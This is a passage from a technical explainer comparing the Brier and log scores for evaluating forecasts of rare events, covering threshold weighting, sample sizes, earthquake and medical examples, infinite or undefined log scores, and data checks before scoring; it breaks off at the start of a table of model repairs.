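The minimum of eight questions was arbitrary, although other minimums from 3 to 16 gave similar results. Merkle and Steyvers searched the family for scores that would remove the average's advantage, so the 53% figure shows that such a result is possible, not that it is typical. Their 95% confidence intervals, 80% to 86% and 49% to 57%, treat the 624 people as independent. But many answered the same questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have affected hundreds of comparisons at once.

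Merkle and Steyvers recommend choosing the average threshold first, then setting α + β according to how certain one is about that average. They found that the choice of α + β made little difference when the average threshold was between 20% and 80%, but could matter more when the average was extreme. Rare events often call for extreme thresholds, so both choices need care. A tightly concentrated score also has a drawback that Merkle and Steyvers call being "practically non-strict". For example, with α = 1 and β = 999, forecasts of 5% and 50% get almost exactly the same score.

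### Is the log score too sensitive near zero?

The economist Reinhard Selten argued in 1998 that the log score is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. He wrote that there is rarely a good theoretical reason to say 0.001% rather than a number 100,000 times smaller, yet that difference could decide which of two theories scores better. He also objected that the log score makes it an "unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable that then happens.

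In *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, McCutcheon defends the infinite penalty with a betting argument much like MacKay's. He adds that even a one-in-a-trillion forecast receives a penalty of only about 28 if the event happens. He also argues that small differences in probability hardly matter on average. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ adds about 0.0001 to the expected log score, and a forecast of 10⁻⁵⁰ adds about 0.001.

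This answers Selten's worry for long-run averages but not for actual records. If the event happens once in 1,000 cases, the forecast of 10⁻⁵⁰ gets a penalty of 115 for that case, which adds 0.115 to its average score. That could easily outweigh the rest of the forecaster's record. Whether one case should count that much depends on whether the forecaster had a real basis for 10⁻⁵⁰.

Selten also wanted a score to have the symmetry of the Brier score's excess loss, which stays the same if the forecast and the true probability are swapped. McCutcheon objects that this symmetry breaks down when one forecast covers several events together. He gives a related example about rain in New York and Tokyo, which both forecasters treat as independent. One forecaster gives 1/2 for each city, and the other gives 1/3 for New York and 4/5 for Tokyo. It rains in both. The second forecaster wins if we add the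 Brier scores for the two cities, with the lower total of 0.484 to 0.5. The first wins, by 0.75 to 0.844, if we apply Brier's original many-category score to the four possible combinations of rain and no rain. Under the log score, the second forecaster wins either way, because the logarithm turns the product of the two probabilities into a sum. This advantage of the log score matters only to someone who might score events jointly, since averaging over separate yes/no forecasts avoids the problem.

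### Betting, locality and learning from evidence

Merkle and Steyvers mention a betting argument in defence of the log score's sensitivity. Suppose a gambler forecasts a probability of q and divides all their money between "yes" and "no" in the proportions q and 1 − q, at prices that imply a probability of m. Their money is multiplied by q/m if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it does not. The logarithm of this multiplier is the market's log score minus the gambler's. If two gamblers start with the same amount and bet this way many times, the one with the lower total log score therefore ends up richer.

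The argument holds exactly for a gambler who reinvests everything and values money by its logarithm. It applies less well to the evacuation official, who makes a yes-or-no choice and doesn't risk everything on each forecast. Other attitudes to risk lead to other proper scores. Merkle and Steyvers point out that building such a score requires users to state how much they value each outcome, which is difficult when many people use the same forecast for different purposes.

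Another argument appeals to locality, Benedetti's condition that only the probability given to what happened should affect the score. McCutcheon illustrates it with a coin toss followed, only if the coin lands tails, by the roll of a die that may be biased. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 70%, but Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of landing on six, and Beatrice thinks it has a one-in-two chance. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Brier's many-category score gives Amy 0.14 and Beatrice a better 0.135, because their forecasts for the die differ.

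The example is persuasive for forecasts with three or more outcomes, such as "no earthquake, a moderate one or a large one", but locality does not distinguish between the two scores for a single yes/no event.

The same restriction applies to a dispute in epistemology, where philosophers use these scores to measure how accurate a person's beliefs are. McCutcheon reports that Don Fallis and Peter Lewis showed in 2015 that the Brier score conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Under this rule, a person who learns that a hypothesis is false sets its probability to zero and scales up the others in proportion. Suppose someone gives three hypotheses probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, and the first is true. Learning that the third is false changes these to 20%, 80% and zero. The true hypothesis's probability has doubled, but the many-category Brier score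 gets worse, rising from 1.22 to 1.28, while the log score improves from 2.30 to 1.61.

Fallis and Lewis concluded that the Brier score is a poor measure of accuracy but did not endorse the log score as its replacement. McCutcheon thinks the log score is probably the only serious contender. The conflict between the two scores disappears when there are only two outcomes, because the Brier score then always improves as the probability given to the true outcome rises. For yes/no forecasts of rare events, the choice still depends mainly on which thresholds matter.

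### Scores for a limited range of thresholds

In medicine, critics have objected that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. Melissa Assel, Daniel Sjoberg and Andrew Vickers made a version of this argument in 2017. In response, Flores and colleagues keep the same weights but count only the users whose thresholds fall between two limits, a and b.

Calculating such a score is simple. Let q* be the forecast moved to the nearest value between a and b, and let y* be the outcome moved in the same way, so that y* is b if the event happens and a if it does not. The restricted Brier score is

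(y − q*)² − (y − y*)².

The second term removes the losses of users outside the range. Similarly, the restricted log score is the log score of q* minus the log score of y*. Both scores are proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts below a get the same score, as do all forecasts above b. A forecast of zero therefore gets a finite score if a is positive.

Flores and colleagues tried this on predicting breast cancer. Doctors may prescribe the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers compared two logistic regression models and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They had adjusted one version of XGBoost to focus on a threshold of 2%. This version did worst over all thresholds, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three models and a log score of 0.193 against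 about 0.156. But it did best between 1.66% and 3%, where its restricted Brier score was about 18% lower than the others' and its restricted log score was about 20% lower.

The ordinary Brier and log scores both ranked the adjusted model last, so choosing between them would not have helped. Flores and colleagues report that the adjusted model stayed ahead under moderate changes to the limits of the threshold range, but fell to last place as the range widened towards all thresholds. A score restricted to a range of thresholds therefore suits forecasts with a known group of users, but it could be badly misleading if someone later used the forecasts with a very different threshold.

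### Itakura-Saito loss

Some researchers want relative errors to count the same however rare the event is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, faced this problem when estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular token, meaning a word or part of a word. They used the Itakura-Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is

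p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of p to q. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and q is 10⁻¹⁰, the loss is about 206, while the squared error is about 10⁻²⁰.

The corresponding threshold weight is 1/t². Thresholds from 0.1% to 1% get a total weight of 900, those from 0.01% to 0.1% get 9,000, and those from 40% to 60% get 0.83. The log score penalizes underestimates less than overestimates, but this extra weight on very low thresholds reverses that. The next table compares estimates ten times too high and ten times too low when the true probability is small.

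| Weight on small thresholds | Score | Penalty for ten times too high ÷ penalty for ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Brier | 100 |
| 1/t | Log | 4.8 |
| 1/t² | Itakura-Saito | 0.21 |

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* shows that the two errors get equal penalties when the weight is t to the power −1.5. The choice of weight can change which method scores better. In the paper's experiments, a method that tended to overestimate could score better than a less biased one under the Itakura-Saito loss, but the less biased method usually scored better under more symmetric losses.

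The Itakura-Saito loss needs a good estimate of p, which a single yes/no outcome can't provide. If the event does not happen, substituting 0 for p makes the loss infinite for every positive forecast. Subtracting the infinite constant leaves a loss of ln q for each non-event. This falls without limit as q approaches zero, so a forecaster could build a very large lead before the first event by giving extremely low forecasts. Buja and colleagues' conditions for a score with a lower limit rule out the weight 1/t² for this reason.

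Wu and Hilton could estimate p because they could run the model as often as they liked. They used 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to estimate the probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited the methods under test to 65,536 runs of the model. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times on average in 4.3 billion inputs, so the lowest values of p are rough.

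The loss is also undefined for an estimate of zero, which several of Wu and Hilton's methods often gave. They dealt with this by transforming each method's estimates with a formula fitted to minimize the loss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that this fitting uses the true probabilities, which would not be available in real use. It instead proposes adding a small constant to t in the weight, which keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite without changing the estimates.

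## How much data does it take to compare rare-event forecasts?

If an event has a probability of 0.1%, the chance that it never happens in 1,000 independent cases is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it never happens, a forecaster who always gave lower probabilities than a rival does better on both the Brier and log scores, however wrong those probabilities were, and a constant forecast of zero gets a perfect score. It takes about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

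A sample that contains one event may still be too small to identify the better forecaster. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of 0.1% and another always gives 0.01%. Over 3,000 cases, the first forecaster gets the better Brier and log scores only if the event happens at least twice, and there is about a one in five chance that it happens less often than that.

### Earthquake forecasts

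Earthquake researchers often have thousands of cases and only a handful of events. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project, compares forecasts with the earthquakes that follow. Forecasters typically divide a region into small cells and estimate the expected number of earthquakes, λ, in each. If testers assume that the number of earthquakes in a cell follows a Poisson distribution, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ).

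The probabilities are tiny because the cells are small. In the five-year forecast for Italy that Serafini and colleagues used, cells are a tenth of a degree on each side, and their probabilities range from about one in a million to one in a hundred. Cutting every cell in half would double the number of cases and roughly halve each probability without adding any earthquakes.

Serafini and colleagues first considered a simpler setting in which every cell has the same true probability and each forecaster assigns the same forecast probability to all of them. The difference between the two average scores then depends only on the share of cells with an earthquake, so a confidence interval for the true probability can be converted into one for the expected score difference.

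Serafini and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is based on exact binomial probabilities. The 95% interval excludes a probability only if, under that probability, a count at least as high as the observed one, or one at least as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance. The more familiar normal approximation is unreliable for such small probabilities. If the interval for the score difference includes zero, they state no preference. This happens exactly when the interval for the true probability contains the break-even rate, at which the two forecasts score equally.

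They applied this rule to 10,000 cells and forecasts of 0.1% and a third of that. The table gives the chance of each result.

| True probability | Score | No preference | Favours 0.1% | Favours 0.033% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 79.1% | 20.8% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Log | 69.6% | 30.3% | 0.05% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 84.5% | under 0.01% | 15.5% |
| 0.033% | Log | 84.5% | under 0.01% | 15.5% |

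The log score's seemingly clear advantage when 0.1% is true comes entirely from the case of exactly 12 events, which has a 9.5% chance. The log score favours 0.1% if there are more than 11 events, while the Brier score does so only if there are more than 12. Both scores favour the lower forecast if there are fewer than two events, so they perform almost identically when that forecast is true.

Serafini and colleagues attribute the difference to the log score's heavier penalty for forecasts near zero. But both scores depend only on the number of events here, so the log score doesn't extract more information from the data. It has a lower break-even rate, which makes it easier to show that the higher forecast is better and harder to show that the lower one is. Under the same rule, if 0.1% is true, an 80% chance of favouring it takes roughly 60,000 cases with the Brier score and 40,000 with the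 log score. If 0.033% is true, it takes slightly under 40,000 cases with the Brier score and slightly over 50,000 with the log score.

Serafini and colleagues also studied the Italian forecast, where probabilities differ between cells and the exact method does not work. For each rescaled version of the forecast, they simulated earthquakes from the original forecast 10,000 times and calculated approximate 95% intervals for the score difference, assuming a normal distribution. With the log score, these intervals contained the true difference between 88% and 96% of the time. With the Brier score, they were too narrow for some versions and too wide for others.

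This is probably because, when all probabilities are multiplied by the same number, every earthquake has almost the same weight under the log score, whichever cell it strikes. Under the Brier score, the weight is proportional to the cell's probability, so the result depends heavily on a few high-risk cells. Because the intervals were unreliable, Serafini and colleagues did not calculate how often the Brier score would favour the true forecast, so their simulation does not show which score needs less data on a realistic map.

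Their main target was a third score, the parimutuel gambling score, which CSEP experiments had used for ranking. Forecasters bet against each other, and each one's reward depends on the average forecast m. A forecaster who said q receives q/m − 1 if the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − m) − 1 if it does not. If the true probability is p, the expected reward is

(q − m)(p − m)/(m(1 − m)).

With two forecasters, this gives the same expected ranking as the Brier score. With three or more, the score is improper, because forecasters can raise their expected reward by exaggerating their disagreement with the average. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and the forecasts are 0%, 0.1% and 0.3%. The average is 0.133%, and the 0% forecast has four times the expected reward of the correct 0.1% forecast.

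Comparing each forecast separately with a common reference forecast doesn't solve the problem. Serafini and colleagues tried this with a reference forecast of 0.5%, again using 10,000 cells and a true probability of 0.1%. The gambling score favoured the 0.033% forecast in a third of samples and the true forecast in fewer than one sample in 10,000.

### Forecasts that vary from case to case

When forecasts vary, the scores depend on which events happen as well as how many. If two forecasters gave an event probabilities of q1 and q2, the difference between their total Brier scores shifts by 2(q1 − q2) when the event happens, and the difference between their total log scores shifts by about ln(q1/q2) if both probabilities are small. Under the Brier score, an event with forecasts of 2% and 1% therefore counts about 11 times as much as one with forecasts of 0.1% and 0.01%. Under the log score,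 the second event counts about three times as much as the first.

If either Anna or Ben has given the true probability in every case, and the cases are independent, the log score's weights are the best possible for testing which of them is right. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests. A test is a list of the possible outcome records that would lead us to reject Ben's forecasts in favour of Anna's. We want the list to have a low total probability if Ben is right, which limits false rejections, and a high total probability if Anna is right, which is the test's power. The best list starts with the records that are most probable under Anna's forecasts relative to Ben's. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between their total log scores, so a test based on that difference has at least as much power as any other test with the same rate of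 false rejections.

For two constant forecasts, a Brier test can match this with a suitable cutoff, because both score differences rise steadily with the number of events. It can do much worse when the forecasts vary. Suppose Anna says 10% and Ben says 11% in 1,000 cases, and Anna says 0.1% and Ben says 0.01% in another 10,000. Anna's probabilities are correct throughout. She gets the better Brier score in about 72% of samples and the better log score in more than 98%. Each event in the first group shifts the Brier comparison by 0.02 towards Ben, while each event in the second shifts it by only 0.0018 towards Anna, so luck in the first group largely decides the result. The example favours the log score because Ben's largest relative errors are all in the second group.

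In practice, both forecasters are usually somewhat wrong, so the lemma does not apply. The two scores may then favour different forecasters in the long run, and more data will only make the disagreement clearer. This happens, for example, with constant forecasts of 1% and 0.01% when the true probability is 0.3%.

Even when the same forecast has the better expected score under both rules, it may be more likely to come out ahead on the Brier score in a given sample. For example, if the true probability is 0.05%, a forecast of 0.1% has a better expected score than a forecast of 1% under both rules. In 250 cases, the 0.1% forecast gets the better log score only if the event never happens, which has a probability of 88%. It gets the better Brier score if the event happens at most once, which has a probability of 99%.

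### Skill scores

Whether a Brier score of 0.001 is good depends on how rare the event is. If the event has a probability of 0.1%, always forecasting zero gets this score on average, and forecasting the base rate gets 0.000999. If the probability were 10%, a score of 0.001 would be far better than the base-rate forecast's 0.09.

Skill scores put this comparison into a single number. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the usual formula as 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's score to a reference forecast's score. With the base-rate forecast as the reference, a skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no improvement on the base rate, and a negative value means the forecast did worse. The same formula works for the log score, and Miloshevich, Cozian and colleagues (2023) used it in *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks*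 to evaluate forecasts of two-week heatwaves in France. They defined a heatwave so that one began on 5% of summer days in their simulated climate.

The table gives the skill implied by the expected scores when the base rate is 0.1%.

| Forecast | Brier skill | Log skill |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | −0.1% | minus infinity |
| Always 1% | −8.1% | −85% |
| Always 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| The true risks: 0.91% in a tenth of cases, 0.01% in the rest | 0.7% | 23% |

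The last forecaster knows which tenth of the cases carries 91% of the risk, yet its skill is only 0.7% under the Brier score, compared with 23% under the log score. Results like this make it easy to see why Miloshevich and colleagues describe the Brier score as less applicable to rare events. But the gap between the two skill scores makes the log score's advantage look much larger than it is. Relative to its random variation, the forecaster's lead over the base rate is only about 1.7 times as large under the log score as under the Brier score. Using the log score would therefore reduce the number of cases needed to detect the lead by about two thirds, which is still useful.

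The base rate should preferably come from earlier data, because nobody could have known the test sample's observed frequency in advance. That frequency is the best constant forecast for the sample, and Hoessly showed by simulation that even perfect forecasts can score worse than this benchmark in small samples. If the sample contains no events, the benchmark's score is zero and the skill score would divide by zero.

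Combining cases with very different base rates can also make a forecaster look skilful. Suppose half the cases come from a town where the event has a 10% probability, and half from a town where it has a 0.1% probability. A forecaster who knows only these two numbers has a Brier skill score of about 5% relative to always forecasting the combined base rate of 5.05%, even though they can't distinguish between cases in the same town. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* argues that the shortcomings of skill scores tend to outweigh their benefits.

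Some forecasters of rare events use measures that depend less on the base rate. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses the Peirce skill score as its main measure of how well forecasts separate events from non-events. The score is the share of events that had a warning minus the share of non-events that had one, so any constant forecast gets zero. But it requires a threshold for turning probabilities into warnings, and with few events, the share that had a warning is as uncertain as any other estimate from so few.

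### Sample sizes and confidence intervals

Confidence intervals should describe the difference between two forecasters' scores on the same cases, rather than each score separately. With 10,000 cases and a true probability of 0.1%, the average Brier score of the true forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, because the number of events varies. That is about 700 times its expected lead over a forecast of 0.033%. But an unusually high number of events worsens both forecasters' scores, so most of this variation cancels out in the difference. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.0000004, which is still about as large as the expected lead.

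In a 2010 study of the Brier score's sampling behaviour, the meteorologist Daniel Wilks found that tests based on the Brier skill score were more powerful than tests based on the raw score, especially for less accurate forecasts of rarer events. He also found that skilful forecasts of relatively rare events require samples of more than 1,000 cases, while much smaller samples are enough for low-skill forecasts of common events.

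In *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008) derived formulas for the uncertainty of both the Brier score and its skill score. In their simulated examples, they needed a few hundred cases to establish that forecasts of infrequent events were skilful. Neither this figure nor Wilks's is safe to apply to an event with a probability of 0.1%, because 300 cases would contain no event 74% of the time and 1,000 would contain one on average.

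Counting events is more useful. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* tested medical risk models, including QRISK2 for cardiovascular disease, on samples with different numbers of events. With 50 events, the average estimate of the Brier score was within 0.1% of its true value. For all the measures and models in the study, the average error fell below a tenth of the estimates' standard deviation at 75 to 100 events. At a base rate of 0.1%, 100 events would require about 100,000 cases. But these results are for the average error over many samples of a single model's performance, and comparing two similar models may take more data.

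The number of events needed also depends on how far apart the forecasts are. If one forecaster gave an event a 50% chance and another gave it 0.1%, the event was 500 times as probable under the first forecast, so even one such event is substantial evidence. Distinguishing a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.033% takes dozens of events.

Waiting for more events can take years. *Radar Maxima* (2025) describes a system for forecasting heavy rain in Germany, trained on data from December 2010 to December 2023 and tested on all of 2024. That year provided limited evidence about rainfall above 5 mm per hour and even less about heavier rain.

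Events that occur together provide less evidence than the same number of independent events. Ten floods in neighbouring towns from one storm, for example, tell us much less than ten floods from separate storms. Wilks found that dependence between successive cases makes ordinary confidence intervals for the Brier score too narrow, and that the problem grows as forecasts become more accurate and events become rarer. *Asymptotic Variance of Brier (Skill) Score in the Presence of Serial Correlation* (2015) provides formulas that allow for weak dependence over time. For earthquakes, which cluster in both space and time, Serafini and colleagues suggest the Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether the average score difference is zero while allowing for correlation between cases.

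Another way to estimate uncertainty is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples of the same size from the observed cases, with replacement. *Predicting Failures of Point Forecasts* (Hallerberg, Bröcker and colleagues, 2011) applied it to predictions of large errors in 1,814 days of temperature forecasts for London's Heathrow airport. Across 20 bootstrap samples, the curves of hits against false alarms varied more for larger, rarer errors.

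The bootstrap becomes unreliable when events are very scarce. If the data contain one event, a bootstrap sample has about a 37% chance of containing none. If the data contain no events, every bootstrap sample will also contain none, and the resulting interval for the event's frequency will be exactly zero at both ends, which wrongly implies that the frequency is known with certainty. By contrast, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 1,000 cases without an event runs from 0 to 0.37%.

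## When is the log score infinite, and when is it undefined?

A forecast of zero gets an infinite log score if the event happens. This score is still well defined, and it ranks the forecaster below everyone with a finite score. The log score is undefined if, for example, a model gives a "probability" of −2%. The difference between two forecasters' total scores is also undefined if both totals are infinite.

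The table shows what the two formulas give for a forecast of zero and for a forecast of −0.02, a value that some regression models can produce.

| Forecast | Outcome | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Event happens | infinite | 1 |
| 0 | No event | 0 | 0 |
| −0.02 | Event happens | no real value | 1.0404 |
| −0.02 | No event | −0.0198 | 0.0004 |

Forecasts of 1 and 1.02 give the same results with the outcomes swapped.

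### A forecast of zero

Gneiting and Raftery allow a score for yes/no events to be infinite only for a forecast of 0 when the event happens or a forecast of 1 when it doesn't. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, explain why a strictly proper score can't be infinite in any other case. If a forecast of 1% could receive an infinite penalty when the event happened, someone who believed the risk was 1% would expect an infinite penalty for reporting it, so honest reporting could not be their single best choice.

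Someone who believes the event is impossible has an expected loss of 0 × ∞ + 1 × 0 from reporting zero. Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, counts zero times infinity as zero, so this expected loss is zero. That fits the fact that −p ln p approaches zero as p does. Under the same rules, a finite number plus infinity is infinity, but adding infinity to minus infinity is not allowed. According to Waggoner, Savage deliberately left the log score out of his 1971 theory of proper scores because it can be infinite, and later authors extended the theory to include it.

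If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of zero is perfect and its log score is 0, but software can fail to return this. The documentation for scikit-learn's *log_loss* function covers both outcomes with one formula:

−(y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)).

When y and q are both zero, the first term is 0 × ln 0. Standard computer arithmetic treats this as zero times minus infinity and returns "not a number" (NaN). Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so one perfect forecast can make the whole average NaN. With rare events, this can easily happen more often than the infinite penalty, because the event usually doesn't occur after a forecast of zero. The solution is to take the logarithm only of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, or to use a function such as xlogy, which returns 0 in this case.

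An older version of scikit-learn's documentation called the log loss "undefined" for probabilities of 0 and 1, although it is 0 for one outcome and infinite for the other. In *MAINT Clean up deprecations for 1.5* (2024), a discussion among scikit-learn's developers, one developer favoured returning infinity when the event happens after a forecast of zero, and another agreed. But they kept the existing behaviour, and the function still replaces zero with a tiny positive number.

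### Is an infinite average fair?

Suppose Clara forecasts 10,000 cases and gives the true probability in all but one, where she says zero and the event happens. Her average log score is infinite, and it will stay infinite however many good forecasts she adds. David, who says 50% every time, averages 0.693 and so ranks above her. If Clara had said one in a million instead of zero, the miss would have added only 0.0014 to her average. Under the Brier score, her forecast of zero adds 0.0001 to her average.

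Clara's forecast, taken literally, meant that the event was impossible, and it happened. A person who really believed in a probability of zero also couldn't learn from evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by some factor, which would leave it at zero. MacKay mentions "Cromwell's rule", the advice never to give a probability of 0 or 1, named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

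But a forecast of zero often isn't a claim that the event is impossible. Clara may have rounded 0.04% down, or a model may have given zero because the event never occurred in its data. The outcome data could also be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that if many true probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, the log score will "blow up" if even one of those outcomes is mislabeled. If an impossible event is wrongly recorded as having happened, a forecaster who correctly gave it zero would have an infinite average score.

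Labelling errors also affect less extreme forecasts. If the true risk is 0.1% and 1% of outcomes have the wrong label, the event will be recorded in about 1.1% of cases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* proves that the true probability is then no longer the best report under the log score. The same is true of the Brier score, because the expected value of any strictly proper score is best when the forecast equals the probability that the event is recorded. Reporting the true 0.1% instead of 1.1% worsens the expected Brier score by about 1% and the expected log score by about 27%.

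An infinite penalty seems right for a deliberate claim of impossibility, but it makes Clara's average useless as a summary of her other 9,999 forecasts. Before accepting the infinite score, we should check that the outcome was recorded correctly and find out where the zero came from. Dropping the infinite cases and averaging the rest would be much worse, because someone who always forecast zero would have every miss excluded and get a perfect score whatever the true risk.

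### Two infinite totals

Suppose a test has 10,000 cases and 50 events, and one model gave a probability of zero to one of the events while another gave zero to 40 of them. Both models have infinite total log scores, so the difference between their scores is undefined. The log score therefore can't rank the two models, however good or bad the rest of their forecasts were. Tests based on the average score difference, such as the Diebold-Mariano test, can't be computed for the same reason.

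Subtracting the models' scores in each case before adding up the differences doesn't help if the models gave zero to different events, because the differences then include both infinity and minus infinity, which we can't add. If both models gave zero to the same event, it is reasonable to count that difference as zero, because two models that give the same positive probability always get the same score. We can then compare them on the other cases.

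Another option is to rank the models by their number of misses, meaning events that happened after the model gave them zero probability, and to use the average of their finite scores only to break ties. This still rewards honesty, since anyone who thinks an event is possible can avoid a miss by giving it any positive probability. It would favour the model with one miss over the model with 40. But a model with one miss would still rank below any model with none, however good its other forecasts were. Clipping or capping avoids this by making every penalty finite, but someone has to choose the limit.

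### Forecasts below zero or above one

If the event happens after a forecast of −0.02, the log score requires the logarithm of a negative number, which has no real value. If the event doesn't happen, the formula gives −ln 1.02, or about −0.0198. This is lower, and so better, than the 0 that a perfect forecast gets, and a forecast of −1 would score even lower, at about −0.693.

In a sample with no events, code that doesn't check the range would therefore rank the most negative forecasts first. This error could easily go unnoticed when events are rare, because even large samples often contain none. The log score is undefined for forecasts below 0 or above 1, even when the formula returns a number, because that number doesn't measure the quality of a probability.

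A compact formula for the log score can hide invalid forecasts. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the Python library scoringrules, gives the score as −log|q + y − 1|, which is correct for valid forecasts. But if the event happens after a forecast of −0.02, the absolute value removes the minus sign and the formula returns 3.91, the same as for a forecast of 2%. The documentation restricts forecasts to the range from 0 to 1, so code that uses this formula needs to enforce the restriction.

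The Brier score is defined even for forecasts below 0 or above 1, because any number can be squared. A forecast of −2% scores 1.0404 when the event happens, which is recognizably wrong because a valid forecast can't score above 1, but averaging hides the error. If the event happens once in 1,000 cases, a constant forecast of −2% gets an average Brier score of 0.00144, which is better than the 0.0034 for a constant forecast of 5%, even though −2% is an impossible probability.

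Yet a better forecast than −2% is always available. Moving any forecast that lies outside the range to the nearer of 0 and 1 lowers its Brier score whatever happens. If q is below 0, the reduction from moving it to 0 is

(q − y)² − (0 − y)² = q² − 2qy.

Because q is negative and y is either 0 or 1, −2qy is never negative, so the reduction is at least q². If q is above 1, the reduction from moving it to 1 is

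(q − y)² − (1 − y)² = (q − 1)² + 2(q − 1)(1 − y),

which is at least (q − 1)². For a forecast of −0.02, the score falls by 0.0004 if nothing happens and by 0.0404 if the event does. Since the score improves in every single case, it also improves on average in every possible dataset.

Any forecast between −2% and 2% gets a better Brier score than −2% whether or not the event happens, so zero is only one possible replacement. But if the event happens, the log score penalty is infinite for a forecast of zero and only 4.6 for a forecast of 1%.

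### De Finetti's theorem

A set of forecasts is dominated if some rival set gets a better total score however events turn out. The statistician Bruno de Finetti used this idea and one about betting to argue that rational forecasts must obey the laws of probability. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane describe his two tests in *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014). Forecasts pass the betting test if no combination of bets at the prices they imply guarantees the forecaster a loss. They pass the scoring test if no rival set is sure to beat them by some fixed amount under the Brier score. De Finetti proved that the same forecasts pass both tests, and that these forecasts must all come from a single probability distribution.

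A forecast of −0.02 fails both tests. In the betting test, a forecast is the price at which the forecaster would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Selling at −0.02 means paying someone 0.02 to take the ticket, so the forecaster loses 1.02 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't.

Forecasts can also fail by contradicting each other, even when every probability is between 0 and 1. Suppose someone gives a 0.1% chance to an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more, but only a 0.05% chance to one of magnitude 5 or more. Every earthquake in the first group also belongs to the second, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Changing both to 0.075% improves the total Brier score and the total log score whether there is a large earthquake, only a moderate one, or none.

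Predd and colleagues proved that if a set of forecasts is inconsistent with every probability distribution, some consistent set gets a strictly better total score whatever happens. If the forecasts are consistent, no other set can do at least as well in every possible outcome. Both results hold for every continuous, strictly proper score, including the log score.

The proof for the Brier score is geometric. Each possible combination of outcomes is a point, with a coordinate of 1 for each event that happens and 0 for each that doesn't. The consistent forecasts are the weighted averages of these points. They form a triangle in the earthquake example and the line from 0 to 1 for a single uncertain event. If a forecast lies outside this shape, the nearest point inside it is closer than the forecast to every possible combination of outcomes, so it has a lower Brier score whatever happens. For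 other scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a more general measure derived from the score's excess loss.

When a penalty is infinite, making the probabilities add to 100% may not improve the score in every case. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of zero and "no rain" a probability of 90%, and we score both forecasts with the log score, where lower is better. Changing them to zero and 100% improves the total if it stays dry, but the total is still infinite if it rains. Changing them to 1% and 99% improves the total in both cases, from 0.105 to 0.02 if it stays dry and from infinity to 9.2 if it rains.

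Predd and colleagues consider only forecasts between 0 and 1, so their theorem doesn't cover −0.02, although de Finetti's result for the Brier score does. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough for the domination result, and that this condition can't be weakened further.

A forecast of zero for an event that could happen is consistent with the laws of probability, even if it is unwise. No other forecast can score better in every outcome, because a forecast of zero gets a perfect score if the event doesn't happen. Neither an infinite log score nor a finite Brier score therefore shows whether a forecast was valid.

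### Checks to run before scoring

- Look for missing values and for forecasts below 0 or above 1. The log and Brier functions in scikit-learn both stop with an error if they find a forecast outside this range, but a handwritten squared-error formula will not.
- Compare the average forecast with the base rate. If someone has entered percentages instead of probabilities, a forecast of 0.1% appears as 0.1, which passes the range check despite being 100 times too high.
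- Count the forecasts of exactly 0 and 1, and how many of them turned out wrong. A finite log loss from scikit-learn doesn't show that there were none, because the function replaces them before scoring.
- Test the code on a forecast of zero with no event, which should score 0 or extremely close to it, and on a forecast of zero with an event.
- Check that the data contain at least one event. If they don't, scikit-learn's log loss function stops with an error unless the user lists both possible outcomes.
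- If the forecasts cover related events, check that they are consistent. Probabilities for a complete set of exclusive outcomes should add up to 1, and a large earthquake should never be more probable than one that is moderate or larger.
- Check the outcome data for errors using the same procedure for every forecaster. Investigating only the outcomes that gave one forecaster an infinite penalty would favour that forecaster.

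## Which models produce zero or negative probabilities, and how can they be repaired?

Some models can output any number, so their "probabilities" can fall below 0 or above 1. Others estimate a probability by counting events, and give exactly zero when there are none. Logistic regression gives probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but they can be extremely close to zero if the data contain too few events. The table lists the main sources of these values and how to change the model to avoid them.

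| Source | Typical problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on a 0/1 outcome | Below 0 or above 1 | Use a logit link |
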